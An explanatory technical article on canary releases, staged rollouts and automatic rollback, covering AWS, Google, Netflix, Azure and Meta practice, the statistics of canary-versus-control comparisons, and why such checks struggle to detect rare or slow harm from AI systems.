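# Canary releases, staged rollouts and automatic rollback, and what they miss in AI systems

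## How a canary release works

In a canary release, a small share of users or machines receives a new version of software first. Operators compare the health of this part of the service, called the canary, with that of the rest, called the control, which still runs the old version. Based on the result, they either widen the release or withdraw it. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by engineers who run Google's services, defines the practice as a "partial and time-limited" deployment, together with an evaluation that helps the team decide whether to continue. The change may be new program code, a configuration file or a data set.

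A staged rollout extends this idea by releasing the new version to growing shares of users or machines, with a check before each increase. If a check fails, a rollback restores the previous version, often automatically. Software companies built these methods to catch crashes, errors and slow responses. AI systems can also do harm that is slow, subtle, rare or hard to undo, and whether the same checks catch such harm depends on how the checks work.

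### Origin of the name

The name comes from coal mining, where carbon monoxide, a colourless, odourless gas, killed many miners after explosions. After investigating an explosion at Tylorstown Colliery in 1896, the physiologist John Scott Haldane recommended that miners carry birds or mice to warn them of the gas, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal Mine?* *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) dates his proposal to 1913, which is too late. In August 1898, *Progress in State Medicine*, an article in the journal *The Hospital*, already reported that "Dr. Haldane's mouse test" had been very useful after a disaster at the Snaefell mine. Birds appeared in Haldane's published work only in the early 20th century, according to Mental Floss' *The Dark History Behind the Phrase 'Canary in the Coal Mine'*, and a British law of 1911 required every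 mine with at least 100 underground workers to keep two or more small birds.

Canaries warned miners of carbon monoxide because the gas affects a small, fast-breathing animal sooner than a person. But a canary server is no more sensitive than the servers around it. It gives early warning only because it runs the new version first and someone measures it separately. The users whose requests it handles bear the risk, as the bird did in the mine.

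### From code change to full release

Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described the company's release process in a 2020 article, which AWS (2021) later submitted to the US standards agency NIST. A release begins with a code review, the last point at which a person approves the change. The reviewer's checks include whether the team could roll it back safely. An automated system then builds the software and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. Next, it installs the new version in a series of test environments. The last environment imitates the live service as closely as possible, including its alarms, and integration tests call the software there as a customer would.

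The live release starts with a stage that AWS calls "one-box". The new version, or canary, runs on a single virtual machine or container and typically handles at most 10 percent of the requests in its region. If it causes problems, the deployment system restores the previous version and stops the release. Otherwise the new version replaces the old one on the region's remaining machines, at most a third of them at a time. The release reaches regions in waves of increasing size. The first wave covers one region with few requests, to limit the damage from a bad change. The second covers a busy region, where customers are likely to use all the new code. In Liguori's example, three more regions follow, then up to twelve, then the rest.

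Between stages, the system waits and keeps monitoring, because some faults are "slow burning" and do not appear during installation. A typical AWS team sets this wait, called the bake time, to at least one hour after each one-box stage, 12 hours after the first regional wave and two to four hours after each later wave. A change therefore takes about four or five business days to reach every region. Teams can also require a minimum amount of traffic, such as 100 calls to a particular function, because waiting does not test the new code if nobody uses it.

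Nobody actively watches most of these releases. Each service has an alarm with thresholds for fault rate, response time, CPU, memory and disk use, log errors and failed health checks. When the alarm goes off during a release, it pages the engineer on duty and starts a rollback, which is often under way before the engineer looks at the problem. Recovery sometimes also needs manual work, so AWS teams do not start automatic releases at night or on weekends, and many avoid Fridays.

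AWS's alarms mostly check the new version against fixed limits, while Google's Canary Analysis Service compares the canary with the control to determine whether the canary is, in Davidovič and Beyer's words, "meaningfully worse". The service collects at least five minutes of data from both groups and runs statistical tests on measures such as the crash rate and the share of failed calls between programs. If any check fails, the verdict is FAIL, and the release tool can roll back the change or alert a person. In 2018 the service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes at Google every day. Kayenta, an open-source tool from Google and Netflix, works similarly but can also return a marginal result. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe a score from 0 to 100, where success continues the release, failure triggers a rollback, and a marginal result can send the decision to a person.

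### Related methods

Several other techniques resemble the canary release, and teams often combine them with it.

- Blue-green deployment keeps two complete copies of a system and switches all traffic from the old version to the new at once. Switching back is easy, but until then a fault affects every user, and the second copy doubles the machines.
- Shadow traffic, which Google calls teeing, sends copies of live requests to the new version and discards its answers, so that no user sees them. The copies can still disturb the live system if both versions share, for example, a store of recent results.
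- A feature flag is a setting that turns one function on or off inside software already in service. AWS describes installing new code with the feature off, turning it on gradually, and turning it off again if problems appear, without any rollback.
- An A/B test divides users in the same way as a canary release, but usually to find out which of two designs works better. In a canary comparison the operators hope to find little difference.

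App stores offer phased releases, which resemble staged rollouts but give the developer less control. Under the fixed schedule in Apple's *Release a version update in phases*, an update goes to 1 percent of users with automatic updates on the first day, then to 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent on the following days, and to all of them on the seventh. The developer can pause the release for up to 30 days in total, and anyone can download the new version manually during the phased release. On Google Play, the developer raises the percentage manually. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* warns that people who already have the new version keep it when a rollout is halted. Google (2018) advised developers to return these users to the old code by rebuilding the previous version under a higher version number and releasing it as an update.

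### Error budgets

A canary release exposes some users to a version that may be faulty. Operators use a service-level objective, a reliability target such as "99.9 percent of requests succeed", to help decide how much of this risk to accept. In this example, the error budget is the 0.1 percent of requests that may fail. In a conference presentation, Google (2015) suggested that beginners simply count successes and server errors in a web server's daily logs and compare the result with their threshold. The team may keep releasing new versions as long as the service stays above its target.

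Google illustrates the saving with a version that fails 20 percent of the requests it receives. Released everywhere at once, it would produce an overall error rate of 20 percent. Given 5 percent of the traffic, and with an old version that almost never fails, it produces

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01,

or 1 percent. In general, the damage is proportional to the share of traffic that the canary receives.

Suppose the service has a target of 99.9 percent successful requests over 30 days. An error rate of 20 percent is 200 times what the target allows and would use up the month's error budget in 3.6 hours. With an error rate of 1 percent, the budget would last three days, leaving much more time to notice the fault and withdraw the version. A very small canary can run permanently. If a service achieves 99.95 percent against a target of 99.9 percent, a canary with 0.05 percent of the traffic could fail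 every request without breaking the target.

The same dilution hides the fault in the total, where an error rate of 1 percent may look like ordinary noise. When operators separate the figures by version, the canary's 20 percent stands out against a control with hardly any errors. AWS therefore gives its one-box stage its own alarms.

Google calls the model very simple. It assumes an even load and that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one. It also covers only availability, and a footnote excludes incidents such as a data leak. The operator allows in advance for some failed requests, and most users can try again. But sending 95 percent of the traffic elsewhere does not help a customer whose records leak through the canary.

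### Size, duration, time of day and metrics

arc42, a project that documents software architecture, puts the usual canary at 1 to 5 percent of traffic. A small canary spares users, but it also collects evidence slowly, especially where requests differ a great deal from one another. Operators can make up for this with a longer trial, until they run into their own release schedule. A team that releases every day cannot run each canary for a week, and a team that releases 20 times a day has to decide very quickly. Running several canaries side by side is a poor way out, because their effects can mix, and Google strongly advises against it.

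The time of day matters because many performance defects, such as conflicts between programs writing to the same database, appear only under heavy load. A release in a quiet hour will probably miss them, but a defect released in a busy hour causes more requests to fail. AWS therefore releases first to a quiet region, to limit the damage, and then to a busy one, to test the code under heavy load.

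Every metric in the comparison needs a definition of acceptable behavior. The system will reject good versions if the definition is too strict and pass bad ones if it is too loose. Adding more metrics does not solve this, because some metrics can change without any effect on users. Processor use can rise this way, for instance, and operators may ignore or switch off a canary process that keeps raising false alarms about it. Google recommends ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and using perhaps a dozen at most. The period over which a metric is averaged also has to fit the length of the trial. If a canary has run for only 30 minutes, an hourly error count will include errors from before it started.

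Splitting the release into stages eases some of these conflicts. In the first stage, when nobody knows how the new version behaves, operators keep the canary small and look for obvious problems such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages get more traffic, so operators can use metrics that need more data.

### Why the two groups run at the same time

A canary and a control run at the same time, under the same load and outside events, so a difference between them points much more directly to the new version than a comparison of the service before and after a full release. Google considers the before-and-after method risky because time is one of the largest sources of change in any metric. If a team replaces the old version everywhere on a Monday, for example, it compares a working day with a weekend, and slower responses may only reflect more people being at work. This method also exposes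 every user to the new version during the comparison.

Even when the canary and the control run at the same time, they can differ for reasons unrelated to the change. A program that has just started may behave differently from one that has run for weeks, so Kayenta's designers compare the canary with a freshly started copy of the old version. The two groups may also share databases and networks, through which a faulty canary can slow down the control. Both then get worse, and the difference between them shrinks. Google therefore recommends checking fixed targets as well as the comparison.

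### Why crashes and slow responses suit the method

A crash or a failed request appears within seconds of the request that caused it. The server automatically logs an error code or a response time, so nobody has to judge the content of the answer. The log can also record which version handled the request, so operators can tell which version failed. In a healthy service these figures are fairly stable, and they change sharply when something breaks. Davidovič and Beyer look for this combination of properties in a health metric, and report that such metrics are "surprisingly rare", even at Google, which records so much about its systems.

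A canary can miss faults that its chosen metrics don't measure, as Google's own worked example shows. The imaginary service supplies simple data such as the price of a product. The chapter lists the correctness of the answers as a possible metric but selects error codes and response time as the best ones. A version that quickly returned the wrong price with a success code would look healthy on both.

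A crash at start-up meets all five of the conditions on which the practice relies:

1. The harm shows within the observation window. At Google a verdict may rest on as little as five minutes of data, and at AWS a typical release is complete within a week.
2. The harm shows in a metric that someone watches.
3. The harm shows in the group that has the new version. A quiet region, or a sample of people who accept automatic updates, may contain few of the users whom a change affects.
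4. The harm shows at small scale. A new version that puts slightly more load on a shared database may cause no trouble with 5 percent of the traffic and overwhelm it with all of the traffic.
5. Restoring the old version undoes the harm. A rollback redirects traffic at once, but arc42 points out that correct service also depends on what the canary has already written to data that both versions share.

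## What a statistical comparison of canary and control can detect

Two groups of servers running the same code will usually produce different figures. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The smallest regression it can detect depends on how much data the canary collects, how many metrics the operators compare and how often they check the results.

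### How Kayenta prepares the data

Kayenta, part of the open-source release tool Spinnaker, has a component called a "judge" that turns metrics into a verdict. Teams can install their own judge, but Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default one. Kayenta first collects each metric for the canary and the control from a monitoring database. Each metric is a series of readings over time, such as the error rate in each minute, so the judge compares two lists of readings rather than individual requests.

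Some readings are usually missing. An error counter, for example, may record nothing while there are no errors. The team can have the judge replace missing readings with zeros, which suits error counts but also makes a broken counter look like a canary without errors. Otherwise the judge ignores missing readings and leaves any metric with no readings out of the score, unless the team has marked it as requiring data. If half or more of all metrics have no data, the canary fails automatically.

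The judge can also remove outliers, which are readings far from the rest. It takes the range between the 25th and the 75th percentile and sets a limit at three times this range beyond each end. Yakimenko (2020), in *Canary Evaluation (for fun and profit)*, a conference talk, shows about 160,000 readings of response time with these percentiles at 33.5 and 43.8. The range is 10.3, so Kayenta's upper limit would be

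43.8 + 3 × 10.3 = 74.7.

About 20 of the readings lie above it. Kayenta's filter is conservative, because it also keeps everything between the 1st and the 99th percentile. Even so, if a fault causes only a handful of extremely slow readings, the filter can remove the evidence of it.

### The Mann-Whitney test, worked by hand

The judge then compares the two lists with the Mann-Whitney U test. This test uses only the order of the readings, so it works whether or not they follow a bell curve. Suppose each group has four readings of response time, in milliseconds:

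- control: 98, 102, 105, 110
- canary: 104, 112, 115, 121

U is the number of pairs in which the canary's reading is higher than the control's. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The canary's 104 is higher than two of the control's readings, and its other three readings are higher than all four, so

U = 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14.

If the two versions performed alike, U would usually be close to 8. Eight readings can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, all equally likely if the versions do not differ. Four of these splits give a U of 14 or more, and another four give an equally extreme U of 2 or less. Chance alone would therefore produce a difference this large in 8 of 70 cases, or 11 percent.

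Kayenta requires 98 percent confidence to report a difference between canary and control, so the probability of chance alone producing a difference at least that large must be no more than 2 percent. Four readings per group cannot meet this standard. Even if every canary reading were higher than every control reading, the probability of chance separating the groups completely, in either direction, would be 2 in 70, or 2.9 percent. With five readings per group, it would be 2 in 252, or 0.8 percent. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends at least 50 readings per metric.

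The judge also estimates the size of the difference, using the median of the differences between a canary reading and a control reading. In the example, there are 16 such differences and their median is 10 milliseconds. The judge calculates a 98 percent confidence interval around this estimate, a range of values for the true difference that fit the data. It labels the metric "High" or "Low" only if the whole interval lies outside a band around zero. The band extends a quarter of the estimated difference in each direction, here 2.5 milliseconds. The judge labels all other metrics with enough data "Pass".

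The band that Spinnaker describes as a zone for ignoring small differences shrinks along with the estimate, so a very small slowdown still falls outside it if the data are precise enough. A team that wants to ignore such slowdowns has to set a separate limit on the ratio between the two averages. Noisy data can hide a larger slowdown. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the team allows an increase of 20 percent and the canary is 23 percent slower, yet the metric passes because the interval is too wide. A "Pass" can therefore mean either that the versions perform alike or that the data were too poor to show a difference.

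### From labels to a score

Teams sort their metrics into groups. A group's score is the percentage of its metrics that pass, so a group in which 9 of 10 metrics pass scores 90. The canary's score is a weighted average of the group scores. Spinnaker uses this simple arithmetic instead of more complex methods because people need to understand why a canary failed.

Two thresholds turn the score into a decision. Spinnaker suggests starting with a three-hour canary judged every hour, a marginal threshold of 75 and a pass threshold of 95. The canary fails immediately if any hourly score is below 75, and it passes only if the last score is at least 95. A canary that scores 90 after the first hour continues, but it fails if its last score is still 90.

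Averaging can hide a serious fault. If a team puts 20 metrics in one group and only the error rate gets worse, the score is 95 (19 out of 20) and the canary passes. Spinnaker advises teams to put an important metric in its own group or mark it as critical. If a critical metric fails, the whole score becomes zero. The team can limit this rule so that it applies only when, for instance, responses are at least 50 percent slower.

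### Why the control starts fresh

A newly started program has empty caches, the stores of recent results that let it answer repeated requests quickly, so its first responses are slow. It also uses a different amount of memory from a program that has run for weeks. Operators who compare a new canary with servers already in service could therefore mistake a slow start for a regression. They could also miss a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it, because the old servers have had weeks to fill their memory.

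Kayenta's freshly started control reduces both risks. It starts at the same time as the canary, with the same number of machines and the same amount and type of traffic. The release does not change the remaining servers. In Kaul and Phillips's example, the canary receives about 1 percent of traffic. A control of the same size receives the same share, so the comparison uses very little of the service's data.

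The fresh start removes one source of error but does not make slow faults appear sooner. Yakimenko advises using canary comparisons mainly to detect immediate effects, such as errors and response times, and finding slow ones, such as inefficient memory use, by other means.

### How Google's service differs

Google's Canary Analysis Service doesn't compute a score, and a single failed check fails the release. Davidovič and Beyer deliberately left out confidence figures because each release tool would then need its own rule for acting on them. The service can also check parts of the system that didn't change. For example, when a team releases a new front end (the part of a program that receives users' requests), the service can compare the back-end servers behind the canary with those behind the control.

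A rule this strict would block many good releases if every check had a fixed limit. Google's service therefore learns which checks usually fail. It can run dozens of tests with different settings on the same metric and record the results. In later releases of the same program, it ignores a failure that past results predict. If a metric normally varies by more than 1 percent, for example, the service soon stops reporting differences of that size, but it takes longer to accept variations of 10 percent.

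This method assumes that bad releases are rare. If a team keeps retrying a faulty release, the service gradually comes to treat the fault as normal and lets it through. For a metric with no history, the service starts with its most generous limits. It also stores only whether each test passed, not the values, so it can judge only relative changes. Davidovič and Beyer report that such comparisons work very badly for a metric that is normally zero. For instance, an increase from one error to two is a rise of 100 percent but may mean nothing. Counts of rare harm are also normally zero, so relative comparisons work badly for them too.

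Fixed limits, like those in AWS's alarms, need little statistical knowledge, but according to Yakimenko they cause more false alarms, miss more faults and take more work to maintain than statistical comparison does. Statistical comparison has trouble with metrics that cluster around two separate values, as response times may when only some answers come from a cache. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a system that also compares a test group with a control group, and selects different checks for different stages of a release. The system shows the owners of each check its precision (the share of its alarms that were real) and its recall (the share of real regressions it caught).

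### How much data a regression needs

For events that either happen or don't, such as a failed request, a short formula gives the approximate number of requests that each group needs:

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' event rates and d is the difference between them. The formula assumes a test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent power, which means it misses a real difference of size d one time in five. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

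The table applies the formula to a software fault and to an increase in harmful conversations with an AI system.

| | Failed requests | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.1 percent | 1.0 per 10,000 |
| New version | 1 percent | 1.5 per 10,000 |
| Average rate p | 0.0055 | 0.000125 |
| Difference d | 0.009 | 0.00005 |
| Needed per group | about 1,100 | about 800,000 |

A canary that handles 10 requests a second collects 1,100 requests in less than two minutes. Suppose a chat service has 10 million conversations a day and sends 1 percent of them to the canary. The canary then needs eight days to collect 800,000 conversations, which is longer than a typical AWS release takes to reach every region. After one day, with 100,000 conversations in each group, the test would have only about a 17 percent chance of detecting a model that causes 50 percent more harmful conversations.

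The two cases differ mainly because of d, the difference operators want to detect, which the formula squares. Halving d roughly quadruples the data they need. Harm that affects only a small group of users is harder still to detect, because most of the canary's traffic comes from other users.

The figure of 800,000 conversations per group also depends on labeling every conversation correctly. About 80 conversations in the control and 120 in the canary would be harmful. No company can have people read all 1.6 million conversations, so it would have to use an automatic classifier. Suppose the classifier finds every harmful conversation but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would then flag about 8,000 harmless conversations in each group, and the 40 additional harmful ones in the canary would hardly change the total. By the same formula, the test would now need about 65 million conversations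 per group.

The formula also assumes that the two groups are the same size and that events are independent. A very large control would roughly halve the sample the canary needs, but Kayenta uses a small, fresh control to make the comparison fairer. Conversations with the same user tend to resemble each other, so 800,000 conversations with a few thousand people contain less information than 800,000 with different people.

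### When no harmful event occurs

A small canary may finish its trial without a single harmful event. The "rule of three" shows how much this proves. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is therefore no higher than about

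3 / n.

After 10,000 conversations without harm, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that would mean 3,000 harmful ones. To show with the same confidence that an event occurs less than once in a million conversations, the operator needs about three million conversations in which it doesn't occur. Again, someone has to be able to recognize the event whenever it occurs.

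### Many metrics and false alarms

Each additional metric gives chance another opportunity to produce an alarm. If a team runs 12 independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46,

or 46 percent. Google's advice to use perhaps a dozen metrics at most therefore still allows a false alarm in almost every second release, if a single failed test is enough to stop it. At Kayenta's 2 percent the figure is at most about 22 percent. Real metrics are rarely independent, because a slow server, for instance, also produces more timeouts. This makes false alarms less frequent than the calculation suggests.

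A team can bring the total risk of a false alarm back to 5 percent by dividing it among the tests, which leaves about 0.4 percent for each of the 12. To keep a power of 80 percent with these stricter tests, each group needs about 75 percent more data. In the example of harmful conversations, the number needed per group rises from 800,000 to about 1.4 million. Kayenta's score and Google's learned exceptions reduce false alarms without requiring more data, but they may miss a real fault.

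### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

Ordinary tests, including Mann-Whitney, keep their stated error rate only if operators run them once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. Operators would prefer to check constantly so they can stop a bad release as soon as possible. If they do this with an ordinary test, which statisticians call "peeking", every check adds another chance that random variation will cross the threshold.

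Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix did this with Kayenta. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated 100 canary tests in which both groups drew their values from the same distribution, so any alarm was false. They ran each test at the 5 percent level after every new pair of values, up to 5,000 values per group. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 simulations, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, another standard method, in 64. The sequential test they proposed raised none.

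A sequential test is designed to account for repeated checks. If the two versions do not differ, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most 5 percent, however often the operators look. Statisticians call such a test "anytime-valid".

The Netflix test estimates the full distribution of a metric in each group, for example the share of videos that start within one second, within two seconds and so on. It surrounds each estimate with a margin of error and raises an alarm when the canary's range and the control's range no longer overlap at some point. For a single look at n values from one group, the margin is

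√( ln(2/α) / 2n ),

where α is the accepted risk of error. With 1,000 values and a risk of 5 percent, this comes to 4.3 percentage points. The sequential test uses a wider margin,

0.85 √( (ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n ),

where e is about 2.718. For the same 1,000 values, this is 8.7 percentage points. The operators may now check after every value, but they need about four times as much data to reach the same precision as with a single look.

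Comparing whole distributions also finds faults that don't show up in an average. If a new version makes most videos start slightly faster and a few start much slower, the average may stay the same. Netflix considers such long delays a severe regression even when they are rare.

A test that stops only when it finds a difference might run forever on a good release. Lindon and colleagues therefore added a second stopping rule. The developer chooses the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and the test also stops when the data show that the true difference is smaller. A release can then pass on evidence that any difference is too small to matter, which is a better reason than the absence of an alarm.

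### Results at Netflix

Lindon and colleagues describe two canary tests of Netflix's client applications, the programs that run on viewers' devices. In the first, the new version increased the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The test detected this after about 65 seconds, at a 1 percent risk of a false alarm. The median delay had increased by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the second, a bug prevented some devices from playing videos, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the company's existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

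The two cases show that the method works on real traffic, but not how often it works, because the article reports no release that the test missed. Both cases also suit the method well, because people start videos on Netflix all the time and each start or failure immediately sends a signal. Lindon and colleagues point out that a rarely used device supplies data much more slowly. The trial may then last so long that viewing habits change during it, which violates the test's assumption that events arrive at a steady rate.

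Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) offers a way around this assumption. If two groups of equal size produce errors at the same rate, the next error is equally likely to come from either group, whether it is a busy evening or a quiet morning. The sequence of errors then behaves like a series of coin tosses. In the simplest version of the test, after N errors, k of them from the canary, the operator calculates

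E = 2ᴺ / ( (N + 1) × C(N, k) ),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N. E measures how much better an unfair coin of unknown bias explains the data than a fair one. If the coin is fair, the probability that E ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the operator can stop at 20 with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

If 16 of the first 20 errors come from the canary, E is about 10 and the trial continues. If 17 do, E is about 44 and the operator withdraws the release. An ordinary test run only after exactly 20 errors would raise an alarm at 15. The test based on E requires two more canary errors because it allows the operator to check after every error.

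Teams that check less often can lose less statistical power. In a group sequential test, they plan a limited number of checks and divide the 5 percent false-positive risk among them. Spotify uses this method for its experiments. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* says the choice of sequential test depends mainly on whether data arrive continuously or in batches, and on whether the team can estimate the experiment's maximum sample size.

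### Harm that arrives late

Some later work applies sequential tests to events that reach the operator indirectly or after a delay, such as support calls. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, analyzed calls to a large streaming company's customer support. Its engineers had rewritten part of an Android application to speed up playback, but a bug made playback crash. Calls from users with the new version increased sharply, and the test detected the difference almost immediately. The company now monitors all its active A/B tests this way. Support calls can reveal a problem that no server metric records, provided that users notice it and complain.

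Memory leaks take longer to show, because a device crashes only when its memory is full, which may take minutes or hours depending on the device and its use. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) presents a method that counts how many devices in each group have crashed so far and estimates how many would have crashed if every device had received the new version. In a real canary test, this method also found the increase in crashes almost immediately, but half of the devices had received the new version and the fastest crashes came within minutes. The first evidence would come much later if only 1 percent of devices received the new version, or if the leak took days to fill the memory.

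In Lindon and Kallus's simulation, the new version produced results sooner but made them less valuable, as when an advertisement leads customers to buy sooner but spend less. The new version appeared better at first, but the old one later overtook it. The sequential method correctly described the difference up to each moment but did not predict how it would change, so checking more often cannot detect harm that has not happened yet. They say an analyst would need very strong assumptions about the future to declare a winner at any point.

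Machine-learning models add another difficulty because the data they receive may change over time, and so may the correct answers, a process called concept drift. Companies often respond by training a new version on recent data. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that the data are still changing during the canary comparison, and that the same change may have corrupted the new version. A fraud detector trained on an unusual week, for example, might beat the old version during that week and do worse afterwards. Operators have usually set the length of the comparison and the margin that triggers a rollback by custom. The paper finds little formal work on canary tests under these conditions, so it treats both as quantities to determine by experiment.

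## How often canary analysis catches bad releases in practice

A canary can only prevent failures that a release causes. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* shows how common these were at Google, based on thousands of postmortems, the reports that engineers write after an outage, from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37 percent of the outages, configuration changes 31 percent, changes in user behavior 9 percent, and hardware 2 percent. Program and configuration changes also deliver bug fixes and security patches, so Google does not conclude that teams should release less.

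Other companies' figures vary. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that bad releases once triggered well over 75 percent of outages at CloudKitchens, which processes food orders. *Incidents*, an engineer's blog post, attributes only about a third of the impact of incidents to changes, and half of that to software releases. The post measures impact rather than the number of incidents, which may explain part of the gap.

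Canary analysis catches only some of these failures. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users. If releases trigger about two thirds of Waze's incidents, as they do at Google, canaries would prevent a little over a third of the incidents triggered by releases. They do not explain how Waze arrived at its estimate. Waze was still testing the release process they describe, and a person had to confirm every result.

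### Why prevented outages are hard to count

When a canary stops a release, nobody learns how much damage the release would have done. The developers of Google's Canary Analysis Service faced this problem when they tried to determine whether the system was worth its cost. They considered an experiment that would let some releases continue despite a failed canary, but expected no clear answer because the severity of an outage depends on many other factors, including luck.

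Instead, they searched the postmortems of large outages for ones the service could have prevented but did not. If a missing feature would have prevented an outage that cost $10 million, they valued the feature at $10 million. This method helps developers decide what to build next, but it does not measure the share of bad releases the service catches.

Davidovič and Beyer nevertheless estimate that the service has "likely" prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a postmortem. They also report that groups at Google without the service have a noticeably higher rate of postmortems. Few operators publish such comparisons, but this one is weak evidence because the groups were not randomly assigned, and those using the service may also be more careful in other ways.

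The service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes each day, a measure of how widely Google used it rather than of how many faults it found. Its developers had made it easy to adopt, at some loss of accuracy, by connecting it to all of Google's major release tools and letting it choose default checks. Detecting a fault did not always prevent harm, because some users ignored a failed canary and released the broken version.

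### Precision and recall at Microsoft

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives more detailed figures for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system it describes, also called Gandalf, monitors each release from the first test environment through the canary and pilot stages to full production. It uses data from the previous 30 days to forecast the normal number of each type of fault, and flags any number more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It does not compare a canary with a control.

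Gandalf runs a fast analysis and a slow one. The fast analysis compares the hour before an update with the hour after it on each machine, and produces a decision in about five minutes. Most catastrophic faults at Azure appear within an hour of the update. The slow analysis covers 30 days and takes about three hours because it processes far more data.

Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs. Its precision was 92.4 percent, so about one alarm in 13 was false. Li and colleagues report a recall of 100 percent, by which they mean that no bad release caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf could have missed a less damaging release without lowering this figure.

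Gandalf also judged more than 1,200 regional releases of the services that manage these machines. It raised 39 alarms, of which two were false, and it missed two real faults. By the usual definition, recall was

37 / (37 + 2) = 94.9 percent.

Li and colleagues report 99.8 percent, which is close to the share of all releases in which Gandalf missed no faults. Gandalf missed two faults, one because the logs were incomplete and the other because the faulty program reported only general timeouts instead of specific errors.

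In the first group, 99.2 percent of the releases that Gandalf stopped had not yet reached production. Gandalf also more than halved the time needed to update all of Azure, because teams no longer had to clear every suspicious alarm by email.

These results depended heavily on engineers' knowledge. Azure's engineers can weight each type of fault, for example giving a high weight to an error that usually indicates a programming mistake. When Li and colleagues removed the weights for new types of fault from an analysis of releases in early 2019, recall fell by 73.2 percent. Engineers could also overrule the system. In one case, a team insisted that the faults Gandalf had found at the canary stage were unrelated to its update, and the release continued. Gandalf stopped the release again at the pilot stage, and the team then found a regression in its own code.

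### How Gandalf attributes late failures

When a machine crashes two days after an update, it has often received other updates since. Azure has more than 300 releases a day, and about 45 percent of its clusters, or groups of machines, receive several updates in a day. Gandalf can separate the effects of these updates because each one reaches different machines at different times.

Each fault counts as a "vote" against every update already installed on the same machine. It counts as a "veto" in favor of every update installed there later, because an update cannot cause a fault that occurs before it arrives. Gandalf adds up the votes over the first hour after installation, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours and the whole period since installation. It then calculates a score for each update:

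S = Σ wᵢ log( (Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1) )

Here Pᵢ is the number of votes in period i, and B is the number of vetoes from faults up to 72 hours before installation. The weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, from the shortest period to the longest. A period counts only if it has more votes than vetoes.

Suppose 32 machines crash once each. On 30 of them, the crash comes two or three days after update A, and on the other two it comes shortly before A. Only the two longest periods contain votes against A, so with natural logarithms its score is

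(2 + 1) × log(29/3) = 6.8.

Update B arrives at unrelated times, so 18 machines crash after it and 14 before it. If most of these 18 crashes come more than an hour after B and no more than 14 come within a day, again only the two longest periods count. The score is

(2 + 1) × log(5/15) = −3.3.

Gandalf therefore attributes the crashes to A, although some machines crashed sooner after B.

A second check measures what share of the affected machines had received the update before the fault, and Gandalf ignores the update if this share is below 80 percent. In the example, the share is 94 percent for A and 56 percent for B. According to Li and colleagues, this check raised precision by 77 percent. Gandalf also gradually reduces the scores of old updates so that it does not keep attributing new faults to them. Finally, a classifier trained on earlier cases determines whether the fault affects enough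 machines and customers to stop the release.

In one case, machines at the canary stage crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to their network software. The update installed a new driver but failed to update the firmware on one type of hardware. Gandalf identified this update as the cause even though many others were under way.

The method can fail when a second update exposes damage done by the first. One faulty update at Azure deleted an important folder without causing an immediate fault. When a later operating-system update tried to use the folder, faults appeared, and Gandalf wrongly attributed them to that update.

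### What a very large fleet reveals

A small canary may never collect enough data to reveal a very small regression. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta finds them by monitoring all its servers after a release. The smallest regression confirmed by developers added 0.005 percent to a service's CPU use. On one Meta platform, about a tenth of some 800 regressions a year are between 0.005 and 0.01 percent. Together they would waste about 4,000 servers.

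The smallest difference that a system can detect is proportional to

√(σ² / n),

where σ² is the variance of the measurements and n is their number. Meta increases n by pooling measurements from the whole fleet. It reduces σ² by measuring each subroutine, a small part of a program, separately. If a subroutine normally uses 0.1 percent of the CPU time, an increase of 0.005 percent of the total makes that subroutine 5 percent more expensive, which is much easier to see. In a simulation, Yoon and colleagues needed data from 50 million servers to see such a change in the whole program, but from only 50,000 to see it in a subroutine.

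Meta's PHP platform runs on more than 500,000 servers. Each server records once a minute which subroutines are running. Detecting an increase from 0.1 to 0.105 percent in a subroutine's share of these records takes about 6.5 million records per group, by the same sample-size formula as for failed requests. The whole fleet produces that many in 13 minutes. A canary with 1 percent of the servers would need about 22 hours, but Meta releases new code on this platform every three hours.

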